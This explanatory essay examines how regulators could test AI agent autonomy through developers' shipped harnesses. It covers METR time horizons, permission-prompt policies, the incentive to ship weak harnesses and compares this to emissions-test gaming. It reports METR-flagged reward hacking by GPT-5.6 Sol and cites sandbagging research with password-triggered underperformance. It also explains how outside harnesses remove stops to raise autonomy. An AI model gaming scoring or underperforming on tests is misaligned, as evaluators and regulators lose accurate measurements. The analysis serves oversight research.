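# Testing AI autonomy only under the developer's shipped product harness

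## What a test of the shipped product measures

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. An agent's autonomy is how much of a task it completes without a person stepping in. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming agents. A user describes a change to a piece of software, and the agent reads the code, edits it and checks the result, with more or less supervision. Some proposals for governing AI would restrict highly autonomous systems and leave AI tools that people direct largely free. Such a rule needs a way to measure autonomy, and one option is to test the product as its developer ships it, with the developer's own software, settings and limits.

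In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Anyone who creates or operates a highly autonomous, general and capable system would be strictly liable for the harm it does, whether or not they were at fault. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing, among other grounds, that the system is weak, narrow or "passive". Licensing would depend on the same properties. A system strong in two of them would need registration before training, then a safety case (an evidence-based argument that it is safe) and independent audits before deployment. A system strong in all three would need official approval of a safety and security plan before training began. If a model is already general and highly capable, the finding on its autonomy therefore decides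 which rules apply.

Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. He includes self-driving vehicles and financial trading bots but not OpenAI's older model GPT-4. He doesn't specify how many steps are enough or how to measure autonomy, and leaves company consortia, non-governmental organisations and public agencies to develop the standards. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of his chapter on permitted "Tool AI", adds that people should stay centrally involved in what a system does, and that any autonomy it has should come with a guarantee, which Aguirre describes as a probability together with a reason to believe it. An inspector would have to run the system to check either condition.

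The result of an autonomy test also depends on what the inspector runs. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They concluded that the boundary between "model" and "system" is unclear in much of the law that relies on it. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. On these definitions, a model alone takes no actions, so an autonomy score always describes a system, and someone has to choose which system to test.

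### One coding task through the loop

The most important component around the model is the harness, the software that turns the model's text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, follows a small job through the Codex harness. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers.

Before the model receives this request, the harness assembles a much longer text, called the prompt. It contains OpenAI's general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions (which folders Codex may write to and when it should ask the user before running a command), and the name of the folder the user is working in. The user's sentence comes last.

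The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a request for the harness to do something. In this case the model returns a call to display the current README file. The harness, not the model, runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. The model can then use the file's contents to produce its next step, such as an edit or another search. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message without a tool call, such as a report that the diagram is in place. The harness then stops and hands control to the user. The closing message may also be a question, in which case the job stays unfinished until somebody replies.

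Models process text in short pieces called tokens. Each pass through the loop uses more tokens than the last because the prompt keeps growing. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in a single pass. When a conversation approaches that size, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The token budget caps the total for a task, and a run that reaches it ends even if the work is unfinished.

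How long an agent keeps working therefore depends in large part on things outside the model. The developer chooses the tools, writes the instruction about asking permission and decides that a message without a tool call ends the run. Without changing the model's parameters, another programmer could write a harness that responds to such a message by checking the work and telling the model to fix what is missing.

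### The score and the harness gap

Some notation keeps these parts separate. Let A(m, h, b) be the autonomy score of model m in harness h with token budget b. The shipped product has the developer's harness, h₀, and the budget that the customer's plan allows, b₀, so a shipped-product test measures A(m, h₀, b₀). The harness gap compares that score with the best that others get from the same model:

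G = max A(m, h, b) − A(m, h₀, b₀)

The maximum runs over the available outside harnesses, meaning those built by anyone other than the model's developer. G is negative if the developer's harness is better than all of them.

Any published value of G must be reported with the budget on both sides. An investigator who wants the effect of the harness alone keeps b equal to b₀. A regulator who wants to know what outsiders can achieve will let them spend what they can afford, and G then combines the effects of better software and more computing. The measured maximum may be too low, because testers try only a handful of harnesses and may miss the best one. Noise tends to raise it, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, and only reruns of the same configuration show how large that part is.

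The quantity A also needs a unit. A widely cited one is the time horizon, which the nonprofit research group METR uses to compare AI agents and explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success for tasks of each human duration. The 50% time horizon is the duration at which that probability is 50%.

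The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, in human working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon does not show how long the agent runs. It also does not mark a clean boundary between success and failure. In METR's example, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

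### Running the test

To test the shipped product, the tester buys an ordinary customer account instead of using the kind of access outside evaluators usually have. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received several things from OpenAI that customers don't get: direct access to the model, a second "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning text and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. That kind of access helps an evaluator find out what a model can do.

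The test record also includes the model, harness version, subscription plan, settings and date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows why the plan matters. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user before acting by default. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Enterprise customers and API users still had to switch the mode on. In the second half of August, a tester on a Pro plan and another on an Enterprise plan could therefore both have used Claude Code's default settings but tested different rules about when to involve a person.

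The tester then leaves the defaults and limits as they are. This is hard because test infrastructure tends to need adjustments. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), for example, a researcher ran both products on METR's tasks with added messages about how many tokens remained and automatic retries when a request timed out. Both changes are sensible, but they make the tested product slightly different from the one customers have. Usage limits raise a similar problem. If a plan cuts off a long job and the customer has to restart it later, the restart is a human intervention, so a test that removes the cut-off has changed b₀.

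The tasks have to be run repeatedly, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. METR's procedure produces roughly 1,000 runs and typically takes one to two weeks, including checks for "reward hacking", in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the work.

Scoring rules can affect a test's result more than all the earlier choices. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR found that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts it classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the larger figure is not a usable estimate. Still, if a law had set a threshold between the two figures, whether the model crossed it would have depended on how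 those attempts were scored.

Last, the tester compares the score with the autonomy threshold, the level above which the rule restricts a system. The rule should specify whether the best estimate or the top of its margin of error has to fall below the threshold, since an estimate near the threshold is weak evidence of which side the system is on.

### Who answers when the product asks

Products such as Codex and Claude Code are built to run with a user present, and they stop to request permission or ask questions. Whoever runs the test has to decide how to handle these stops, and no option is neutral.

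In an invented example, a product is tested on ten tasks, each of which would take a skilled person eight hours. It completes six when the tester approves every request, but in four of those six runs it asks for permission at least once. Under a rule that doesn't penalize requests for approval, the product succeeds on 60% of the tasks, which puts its 50% time horizon above eight hours. Under a rule that nobody replies and a waiting run counts as a failure, it succeeds on 20%, and its horizon is well below eight hours. If restrictions apply above a threshold of eight hours, the product is restricted only under the first rule, even though the model, harness, budget and tasks are the same.

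A tester who approves every permission prompt is a fair stand-in for the typical customer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. It also arranged a study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one plainly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. A test that assumes every prompt stops the AI would therefore overstate how much supervision the product receives.

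Agents also stop for reasons other than approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons why Claude Code ended its turns in ordinary use. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked for a vague request to be clarified, and in 12% it lacked a password or some other form of access. Requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. Replying "yes" would not resolve most of these stops. Users also push back more when there is something to judge, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Thoughtful replies from a tester add human skill to the score, but without any replies the test may measure how the product behaves with no user present. METR saw signs of this with GPT-5 in Codex, which ended many runs with a short report and an offer to do more work, even though there was no user to reply.

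Newer defaults reduce the difficulty but don't remove it. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the tester still needs a policy for responding. The most defensible policy is to write a script before the test that answers "yes" to permission requests and gives a fixed, uninformative reply to questions, and to log every exchange. A regulator can then use the log to calculate the score under more than one rule and check whether the verdict changes.

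### Five user roles and a certificate

Another response is to have the test measure the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. On this view, autonomy is the developer's design decision and is separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined job. The paper names its five levels after the user's role at each, and the last column of the table applies them to a test.

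| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What a tester would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The plan and all the main decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time | Part of the work itself |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and consults the user for preferences and expertise | Feedback and direction |
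| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only for obstacles such as a missing password or a consequential action | Approvals and credentials |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone; the user can watch the logs and use an emergency off-switch | Nothing |

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the tasks with no user. An agent that reaches the mark is at level 5. If it falls short, a standby user, either a person or another AI system, gives only approvals and rejections in the next round, then feedback, and so on until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level. This avoids the approval problem, because the tester doesn't have to pick one rule in advance.

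The result would support an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. In the notation above, a certificate covers one m and one h in one setting, so a new tool or environment can invalidate it. The developer would then have to apply again, though minor changes would get a quicker review.

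The assisted evaluation assigns a lower level to an agent that needs help, whether because its developer built in a stop or because it is not good enough to finish alone. This weakness matters for regulation, and it conflicts with Feng and colleagues' aim of keeping design and capability separate. A(m, h₀, b₀) is ambiguous in the same way, because a low score may reflect a weak model, a restrictive harness or a small budget, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The difference matters to anyone worried about outside harnesses, because another programmer can remove a stop much more easily than improve a model.

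Feng and colleagues see a version of this problem in companies' own safety rules, some of which set risk thresholds by whether an AI can complete certain tasks alone. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent fails the same test because it needs a user's approval. The researchers argue that if the user can approve with one click, the two agents carry similar risks.

### The case for testing what ships

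Despite these complications, there are solid reasons to test the product rather than the model's full potential, the most direct being that customers use products. Anthropic's usage study compared what its models could do in tests with what people let them do. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In actual use of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile about 42 minutes. The figures are not directly comparable, since METR's describes task difficulty and Anthropic's is elapsed time, but Anthropic still concluded that people give its models less latitude than the models can handle. It described autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and a test of the model alone leaves out the user and the product.

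A shipped-product test uses a fixed script that can only approximate a real user, and real users change their settings. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A test at default settings therefore describes the product as new users first encounter it. Testers can partly correct for this by repeating the test with the product's most permissive settings, which still uses only the developer's harness.

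The test also gives developers credit for limits that work. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five levels for public-sector and other regulated uses, and describes the "checkpoint", a pause that occurs at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced. Adding a checkpoint moves that step towards level 4, and removing one moves it towards level 5. If an agent prepares a complete case file and then waits for an official to sign it off before anything enters the public record, a shipped-product test with a suitable approval rule would record the wait. A test that runs the model in the tester's own harness would give the same score whether or not the developer had built the checkpoint, so developers would have less reason to build one.

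A more practical advantage is that a second laboratory can repeat the test by buying the same plan, installing the same version and following the same script. With Codex, a tester can also keep an exact copy of the harness, because OpenAI publishes its code. A search for the most autonomy that anyone could extract is harder to repeat because the result depends on the searchers' skill and patience, so two honest teams may reach different answers.

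Fairness also bears on whether to test only the shipped product. Nobody can list all the harnesses that strangers might write, so a developer can hardly show that none of them would push its model over a threshold. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) object to placing the whole burden on any one party in the supply chain, because that party would then be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. A developer does know and control its own harness. But Reed and colleagues also want regulation to reach the other firms that adapt a model and shape its risks, and a test confined to the shipped product does not cover those firms.

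Aguirre's definitions cover more than the shipped product. His category of strong autonomy includes systems that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks, and a system counts as passive only if its ability to act alone stays very limited "even under modest modification". If swapping the harness is an easy modification, a low score for the product is not enough to classify the system under his proposal. It may also matter that the result depends on a harness the developer chooses.

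### An invented threshold of eight hours

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law restricts any AI system with a 50% time horizon above eight hours. A tester buys a company's coding agent, keeps the default settings and limits, approves every permission request, and measures a time horizon of five hours, so A(m, h₀, b₀) = 5. This is below the threshold, so the company may sell its product as a tool.

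Eight hours is a modest threshold by current standards, since even the lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was above it in June 2026. METR stresses that its tasks are self-contained and that its human completion times resemble those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day. A product that scores five hours will still complete some eight-hour tasks, though fewer than half.

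The model's result in the company's own harness is three hours below the legal threshold. If someone else's harness raises that result by more than three hours, the same model exceeds the threshold.

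## Why a developer might ship a weak harness

A difference of that size can be unintentional, because outsiders have written better software than the developer's own engineers. But a developer that knows where the threshold is can also choose to stay under it. It might leave out a tool, shorten the runs or make the agent stop and wait at some point. It could then pass the test and still sell the same model through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A short calculation can show whether that makes business sense.

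### What a weak harness costs and saves

Let L be the revenue that the product loses in a year because its harness is weaker than it could be. Some of the customers who leave the product will go on using the model by API through outside harnesses, and r is the share of L that the developer recovers from them. C is the yearly cost of crossing the autonomy threshold, which might include insurance against strict liability, audits, delays and sales that the rule forbids. The weak harness costs the developer (1 − r)L and saves it C, so it pays when

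C > (1 − r)L

Suppose, with invented figures, that L is $200 million and C is $120 million. If r is 0.75, the developer recovers $150 million through the API. It loses the other $50 million but avoids the $120 million in C, so it comes out $70 million ahead. If r is 0, it gives up $200 million to save $120 million, and would do better to ship its best harness and accept the restrictions. The break-even point is r = 1 − C/L, or 0.4 with these figures. A real company would use profits instead of revenue, since API sales may earn more or less per dollar than subscriptions.

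A high r means that customers can get most of what they want from outside harnesses. The incentive to ship a weak harness is therefore strongest when r is high, which is also when the shipped product's score is the poorest guide to what customers do with the model. With r at 0.75, the rule would have moved most of the autonomous use into harnesses that nobody tested. If the developer of a hosted model offers no API, customers have only the shipped harness, so r is close to zero, the incentive is weaker, and the test is more accurate.

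A more severe rule makes C larger and gives developers more reason to game the test. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. No company would give up $200 million to save that much unless it expected to recover more than 99.8% of the loss. C could be far larger under Aguirre's proposal, because if regulators refused to approve a system's training, C would be everything the system might have earned.

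L can also vary. A developer that wants to pass will look for the change that lowers the measured score most while bothering customers least.

### Adding a person for appearance's sake

Yew and colleagues study how companies might respond to the AI Act without breaking it. They use the term "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and define it as a strategy that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense. Weakening a harness to pass an autonomy test would fit this definition. The developer submits exactly the product it sells, but the public is no safer if customers run the model elsewhere. The strategy makes economic sense when the inequality above holds.

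A company can try to place its system outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or get the system into a category with lighter duties. Yew and colleagues describe one way to escape the Act's scope, adding "human veneers", that closely resembles a weak harness. The Act defines an AI system as having some autonomy, meaning some independence from human involvement. A company could put a person between the system and its effects, then argue that the product only gives advice that the person is free to ignore. Legal scholars have similarly argued that companies can sometimes escape US rules on medical devices by having a medical professional review the output.

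Yew and colleagues object that people tend to over-rely on AI advice, so adding a person may not reduce the risk. Claude Code's users accept nearly all of its permission prompts, which supports this objection.

A veneer can also be cheap. Suppose the developer adds a confirmation request before the last step of every long job, and the nuisance costs it $10 million a year instead of $200 million. If the tester counts an unanswered request as a failure, the product's score falls sharply and the developer avoids a C of $120 million. The trade is profitable even if r is zero, so it doesn't depend on outside harnesses. A tester can remove most of this benefit by answering routine requests with "yes".

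Yew and colleagues look outside AI for precedents. In their account, Chrysler designed a small vehicle for 2001 with a distance between the wheels that made it a "light truck" under US environmental rules, which were less demanding for light trucks than for passenger cars. Light trucks were also subject to an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats and seatbelts to turn them back into light trucks. The law blog Written Description (2016) gives the first half of this story, taken from the legal scholar Dan Burk, and identifies the vehicle as the PT Cruiser.

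The US Justice Department said that Ford imported more than 160,000 Transit Connect vehicles from Turkey between 2009 and 2013 (UPI, 2024). It alleged that Ford fitted some of them with temporary rear seats that were "never intended to, and never would, be used", so that it paid a 2.5% duty instead of 25%. Ford agreed to pay $365 million but, according to Automotive Dive, did not admit liability. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) notes that a federal appeals court had upheld the customs service's decision to classify the vehicles as cargo vans five years earlier.

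The equivalent in an AI product would be an approval step that is on in the default settings the tester uses but that customers switch off on their first day.

### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Car emissions offer a measured precedent, because regulators and researchers have compared what vehicles emit in the official test with what they emit in use. For heavy-duty vehicles, US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*) define a "defeat device" as an auxiliary device that makes the emission control system less effective under conditions reasonably expected in normal use. A manufacturer may still reduce emission control if the official test already covers those conditions, if the reduction protects the vehicle against damage or accident, or if it goes no further than starting the engine requires. There is also an exception for emergency vehicles, to keep them from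 losing power while responding to an emergency.

The rules for cars, which FindLaw reproduces, ban defeat devices too, and let the regulator test a vehicle under any conditions likely in ordinary driving. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a manufacturer whose design was under investigation had to show that the design did not "unnecessarily reduce" the emission control achieved in the official tests.

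Volkswagen broke these rules on a large scale. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine for the US market. They and their managers realized that they couldn't meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough customers, so the engineers wrote software that detected the published sequence of speeds used in the laboratory test. The car met the standard during a test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2014 the engineers improved the detection by adding a check of the steering wheel's angle, which hardly changes when a car is on rollers.

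That year researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements that differed widely from the laboratory results. Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent explanations for the difference. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in September 2015. A week later, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, it announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion over about 590,000 cars. With $15.7 billion in earlier settlements, the total came to about $34,000 per car.

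Other carmakers improved their results without hidden software. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) explains that the European fuel test's rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test vehicle, so companies removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over bodywork seams and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to the particular speeds and accelerations of the test.

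To measure the effect, the two economists used fuel-card records from about 266,000 Dutch drivers, covering 24 million visits to the pump, to compare each car's fuel use on the road with its official figure. Road consumption was about 12% above the official figure for the oldest models and almost 55% above it for models released in 2014. In between, the European Union announced its first binding standard in 2007 and began enforcing it in 2012. The gap grew at every carmaker they examined, and they estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the rules arrived was false.

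The standard applied to all carmakers and came in gradually, so Reynaert and Sallee had no unaffected group for comparison. They infer gaming from the timing and from ruling out other explanations, such as changes in traffic, the mix of models and the age of the cars. The rise stayed between 34 and 46 percentage points in every check.

Their simulations also suggest that customers may not object. Buyers gained on balance from the gaming, even when it fooled them, because it saved carmakers money and kept prices down. The same may be true of coding agent users, if they can get a stronger harness elsewhere without paying for anybody's compliance. Competitors would also feel pressure to game the rules, since regulation in the simulations roughly tripled what a single firm gained by gaming while all the others stayed honest.

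The European Union began introducing a more realistic test in 2017. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) checked it against data from fuel meters on board about 8 million cars. For cars with combustion engines, including hybrids that don't plug in, carbon dioxide emissions on the road were 18% above the official figure for 2021 registrations and 19% above it for 2023. For plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, the excess rose from 265% to 401%. The main reason was that the test overestimates how much of the driving is electric.

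A plug-in hybrid's official emissions figure is too low, even without any trick by the carmaker, because it assumes that owners will use the car in a way that many of them don't. An autonomy test of the shipped product similarly assumes that customers will use the developer's harness. Companies that benefit from such an assumption may defend it. The EU plans to correct the calculation for plug-in hybrids in 2027, and according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, carmakers want the EU to cancel the change.

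### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently for regulators and customers, whereas a developer that sells a weak harness gives testers and customers the same product. A regulator applying the definition of a defeat device would look for a control that becomes less effective in normal use, but would find that normal use matches the test.

Driving the cars on the road, the method that caught Volkswagen, would also fail here. The equivalent is giving the developer's product real work, and the product would do that work about as poorly as it did the test. The model would score higher only if somebody connected it to different software.

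A developer could build a true defeat device, for example a harness that recognizes a tester's account or a well-known set of tasks and stops early. Yew and colleagues discuss "sandbagging", in which a developer adjusts the model itself to underperform on tests, and compare it to Volkswagen's software. They cite research in which a password in the prompt changed how well a specially trained model did on a benchmark. Testers can make a defeat device harder to build by using ordinary customer accounts and private tasks, but neither precaution helps against a harness that is openly weak.

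The difference also matters for the developer's calculation. If a company that games a test expects to pay a penalty F with probability p, gaming pays only when

C > (1 − r)L + pF

Volkswagen's F was very large because its staff had lied to regulators and customers for years. A developer that ships a weak harness and describes it accurately has not lied. Unless the rule itself forbids weakening a product to pass, pF is therefore close to zero and the original inequality still holds. The carmakers' taped seams and the plug-in hybrids are closer comparisons than Volkswagen's software, and they suggest that a gap can grow large without anyone breaking the law.

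### Competition between harnesses

Developers also have a strong commercial reason to ship the best harness they can. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, observe that most of the engineering on coding agents goes into the harness, and that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day. Vendors also advertise how well their harnesses perform. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, claims a gain of 2.4 percentage points over Claude Code when both run Zhipu's own model. A company that deliberately shipped a worse harness would make it easier for competitors to advertise theirs as better.

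Competition can raise or lower the cost of a weak harness, depending on where dissatisfied customers go. A customer may keep the model and change the harness, which adds to r, or move to a rival's model, in which case the developer recovers nothing. When several companies offer models of similar quality, r is likely to be low and a weak harness expensive. But customers will put up with the trouble of an outside harness to keep a model that is clearly ahead. The incentive to ship a weak harness may therefore be greatest for the developer with the most capable model, whose classification matters most to a regulator. That developer can still lower r, for instance by barring outside harnesses from its cheaper subscriptions.

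Neglecting its harness may not be enough for a developer that wants to score below a threshold. Liu and Han found that swapping one widely used harness for another often changed results on coding tasks no more than rerunning the same harness did. If the same holds for longer jobs, the developer would have to make more drastic changes, such as removing tools, capping the token budget or adding stops. Customers would notice these, and an inspector could too.

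The evidence that AI developers would act as carmakers did is still indirect, and consists of the arithmetic and the behaviour of other industries. Autonomy thresholds of this kind are only proposals. The AI Act is law, but Yew and colleagues reported in 2025 that little avoision had been documented so far, because the Act was new and companies were still working out their response.

### Telling a genuine limit from a nominal one

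A product may score low for good reasons. For example, a developer may make an agent stop after 30 minutes and ask whether to continue so that a person can catch mistakes before they build up. The developer may also want to keep abandoned jobs from running up computing costs, which depend heavily on the harness. Liu and Han found that, for one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest on the same tasks. Or the developer may have added the stop because it knows that testers count an unanswered question as a failure. The stop looks the same in all three cases, but each reason implies something different about where the limit should apply.

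| Reason for the limit | Where it should apply | Evidence against that reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | To risky actions, in every product where the developer can impose it | The developer sells the model by API for the same work and asks for no comparable safeguard |
| Cost | To expensive runs, with more available at a higher price | Customers can't buy a longer run at any price |
| Passing the test | To whatever the test measures, just far enough to get under the threshold | The limit is older than the rule, or stays when regulators raise the threshold |

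An inspector could also look for some more specific signs. They are proposals, not an established method, and each can have an innocent explanation.

One possible sign of gaming is that the customer can remove the limit with a setting. Suppose the agent scores five hours with the 30-minute stop and nine hours without it, and the threshold is eight. Whether the agent crosses the threshold then depends on a setting the customer controls. This doesn't prove gaming, because developers often let experienced users turn off safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's permission prompts. An inspector would want to know how much of the product's real use happens with the limit off, how soon new customers turn it off, and whether an employer can lock it on. The same questions apply if the developer removes the limit in an update shortly after the test.

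A stronger internal version of the harness is harder to detect. Some difference from the product is normal, because staff often try features before release and may work on computers where a mistake does less damage. The difference becomes suspicious if the internal version is finished, is used for the same kind of work that customers do, and differs from the product mainly in lacking the limit. A regulator would need access to internal release records or the power to question employees to establish that.

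Documentation is easier to check because most of it is public. Any company with an API explains how to connect other software to it, so those instructions mean little by themselves. But if help pages or sales staff send customers who want long unattended runs to particular outside harnesses, the developer is counting on r and can hardly argue that the limit in its own product exists for safety. Yew and colleagues identify a related incentive in the AI Act. A company that changes a system's intended purpose can take over the original provider's duties, so providers have reason to describe the intended uses narrowly. An inspector could compare what the developer tells the regulator its product is for with what it tells customers they can build.

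A regulator may not have to prove what the developer intended. The emissions rules list the acceptable reasons for reducing a control and require the manufacturer to justify its design. An autonomy rule could require the same of developers for any limit that significantly lowers the score. The maker of the agent with the 30-minute stop might say that the stop exists for safety and produce records of mistakes that users caught there. If the records showed that almost everyone pressed "continue" within a few seconds, the regulator could score the product without the limit.

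## How outside developers get more autonomy from the same model

A few lines of code can replace a customer who presses "continue" every 30 minutes. Anyone who reaches a model through its API, or runs downloaded weights, can write a new harness for it, and the model developer's stops and limits apply only if the outsider copies them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness's work into six jobs: deciding what the model observes, managing its context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing progress and verifying results. An outside developer can reimplement any of these.

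Outside developers have built their own harnesses since 2023, when programmers with no connection to OpenAI put its GPT-4 model into loops that broke a goal into tasks and kept prompting the model to work through them. The best known of these programs was AutoGPT, which Guo and colleagues still list among the open-source platforms for building agents. Models of that period gained little from long runs. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many models used to stop improving early because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly. In its cybersecurity tests, the institute found that this changed with models released from November 2025 onwards. Better models have therefore made outside harnesses more useful.

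### Removing stops and restarting the agent

The easiest change is to remove the pauses. An outside harness can run each command without asking for approval and reply with a fixed instruction to continue whenever the model ends its turn. In the invented example of the ten eight-hour tasks, this change alone raises the unattended score from 20% to 60% without making the model any better at the work.

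If the agent stopped because it needed a decision from the user, telling it to continue forces it to guess, and a wrong guess early in a long job can spoil the rest of the work.

A harness can also restart an agent that stops too soon. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several harnesses on the same tasks and read the run records. When a model hit the output length limit mid-response, PI, a very simple harness, ended the run, while the openJiuwen framework kept the partial reasoning and asked the model to continue. This kept 100 runs going, and 48 of them scored above zero.

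Persistence doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. OpenHands, another outside harness, ends a run after several identical failed actions. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of those Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete editing command. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses. Li and colleagues found that models usually start repairs by themselves if the harness reports the failure in a form they can use. PI set no default time limit on commands, so in 34 runs the final command never finished and the model received no report of a problem.

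### What a reliable check is worth

Trying again can produce much larger gains, provided something can tell a success from a failure. Suppose an agent completes a task on 30% of its attempts. If five attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83

If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts at a task, a harness that runs five independent attempts has an 83% chance of getting at least one success. The user benefits from this only if a check picks out a successful attempt. If the harness picks one of the five at random, the success rate is still 30%.

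Checks are even more valuable inside a long job. If a job has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and one failed step ruins the result, the whole job succeeds 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. If the harness checks every step and retries a failed one once, a step fails only if both attempts fail. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the job succeeds 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or about 90%. On average, the retries add only one step's work. Running the entire job twice would take much more work and produce a success only about 58% of the time.

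Checking each step and retrying it once if it fails can raise an agent's success rate per step from 90% to 99%. At 90%, the agent's chance of finishing a task falls to one half after six or seven steps, but at 99% it takes about 69. If all steps take a person equally long, the retry makes the 50% time horizon about ten times as long with the same model.

Both calculations assume that attempts fail independently and that the check is always right, but usually neither is true. An attempt often fails because the model misunderstands the task or lacks knowledge it needs, and the next attempt will probably fail for the same reason. The 30% average might mean that the model succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Five attempts would then produce a success on about 49% of the tasks, not 83%.

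A weak check causes a different problem, because it lets failed attempts through. Suppose it wrongly approves one failed attempt in five, and the harness stops at the first approval. On the task with a 30% success rate, up to five attempts then give a correct result about 64% of the time, and more attempts can't raise this above 68%.

| Retry arrangement for the ten-step job | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
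|---|---|
| No retries | 35% |
| One retry, perfect check, independent errors | 90% |
| One retry, but the check misses half of the failures | 57% |
| One retry, but a second attempt succeeds only 30% of the time | 48% |
| One retry with both problems | 41% |

Results from repeated attempts at the same task are strongly correlated. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, each combination of model and harness tried every task three times. On average, single attempts passed 42.9% of the time, and at least one of the three attempts passed on 59.9% of tasks. The second figure would have been about 81% if all tasks had been equally hard and all attempts independent.

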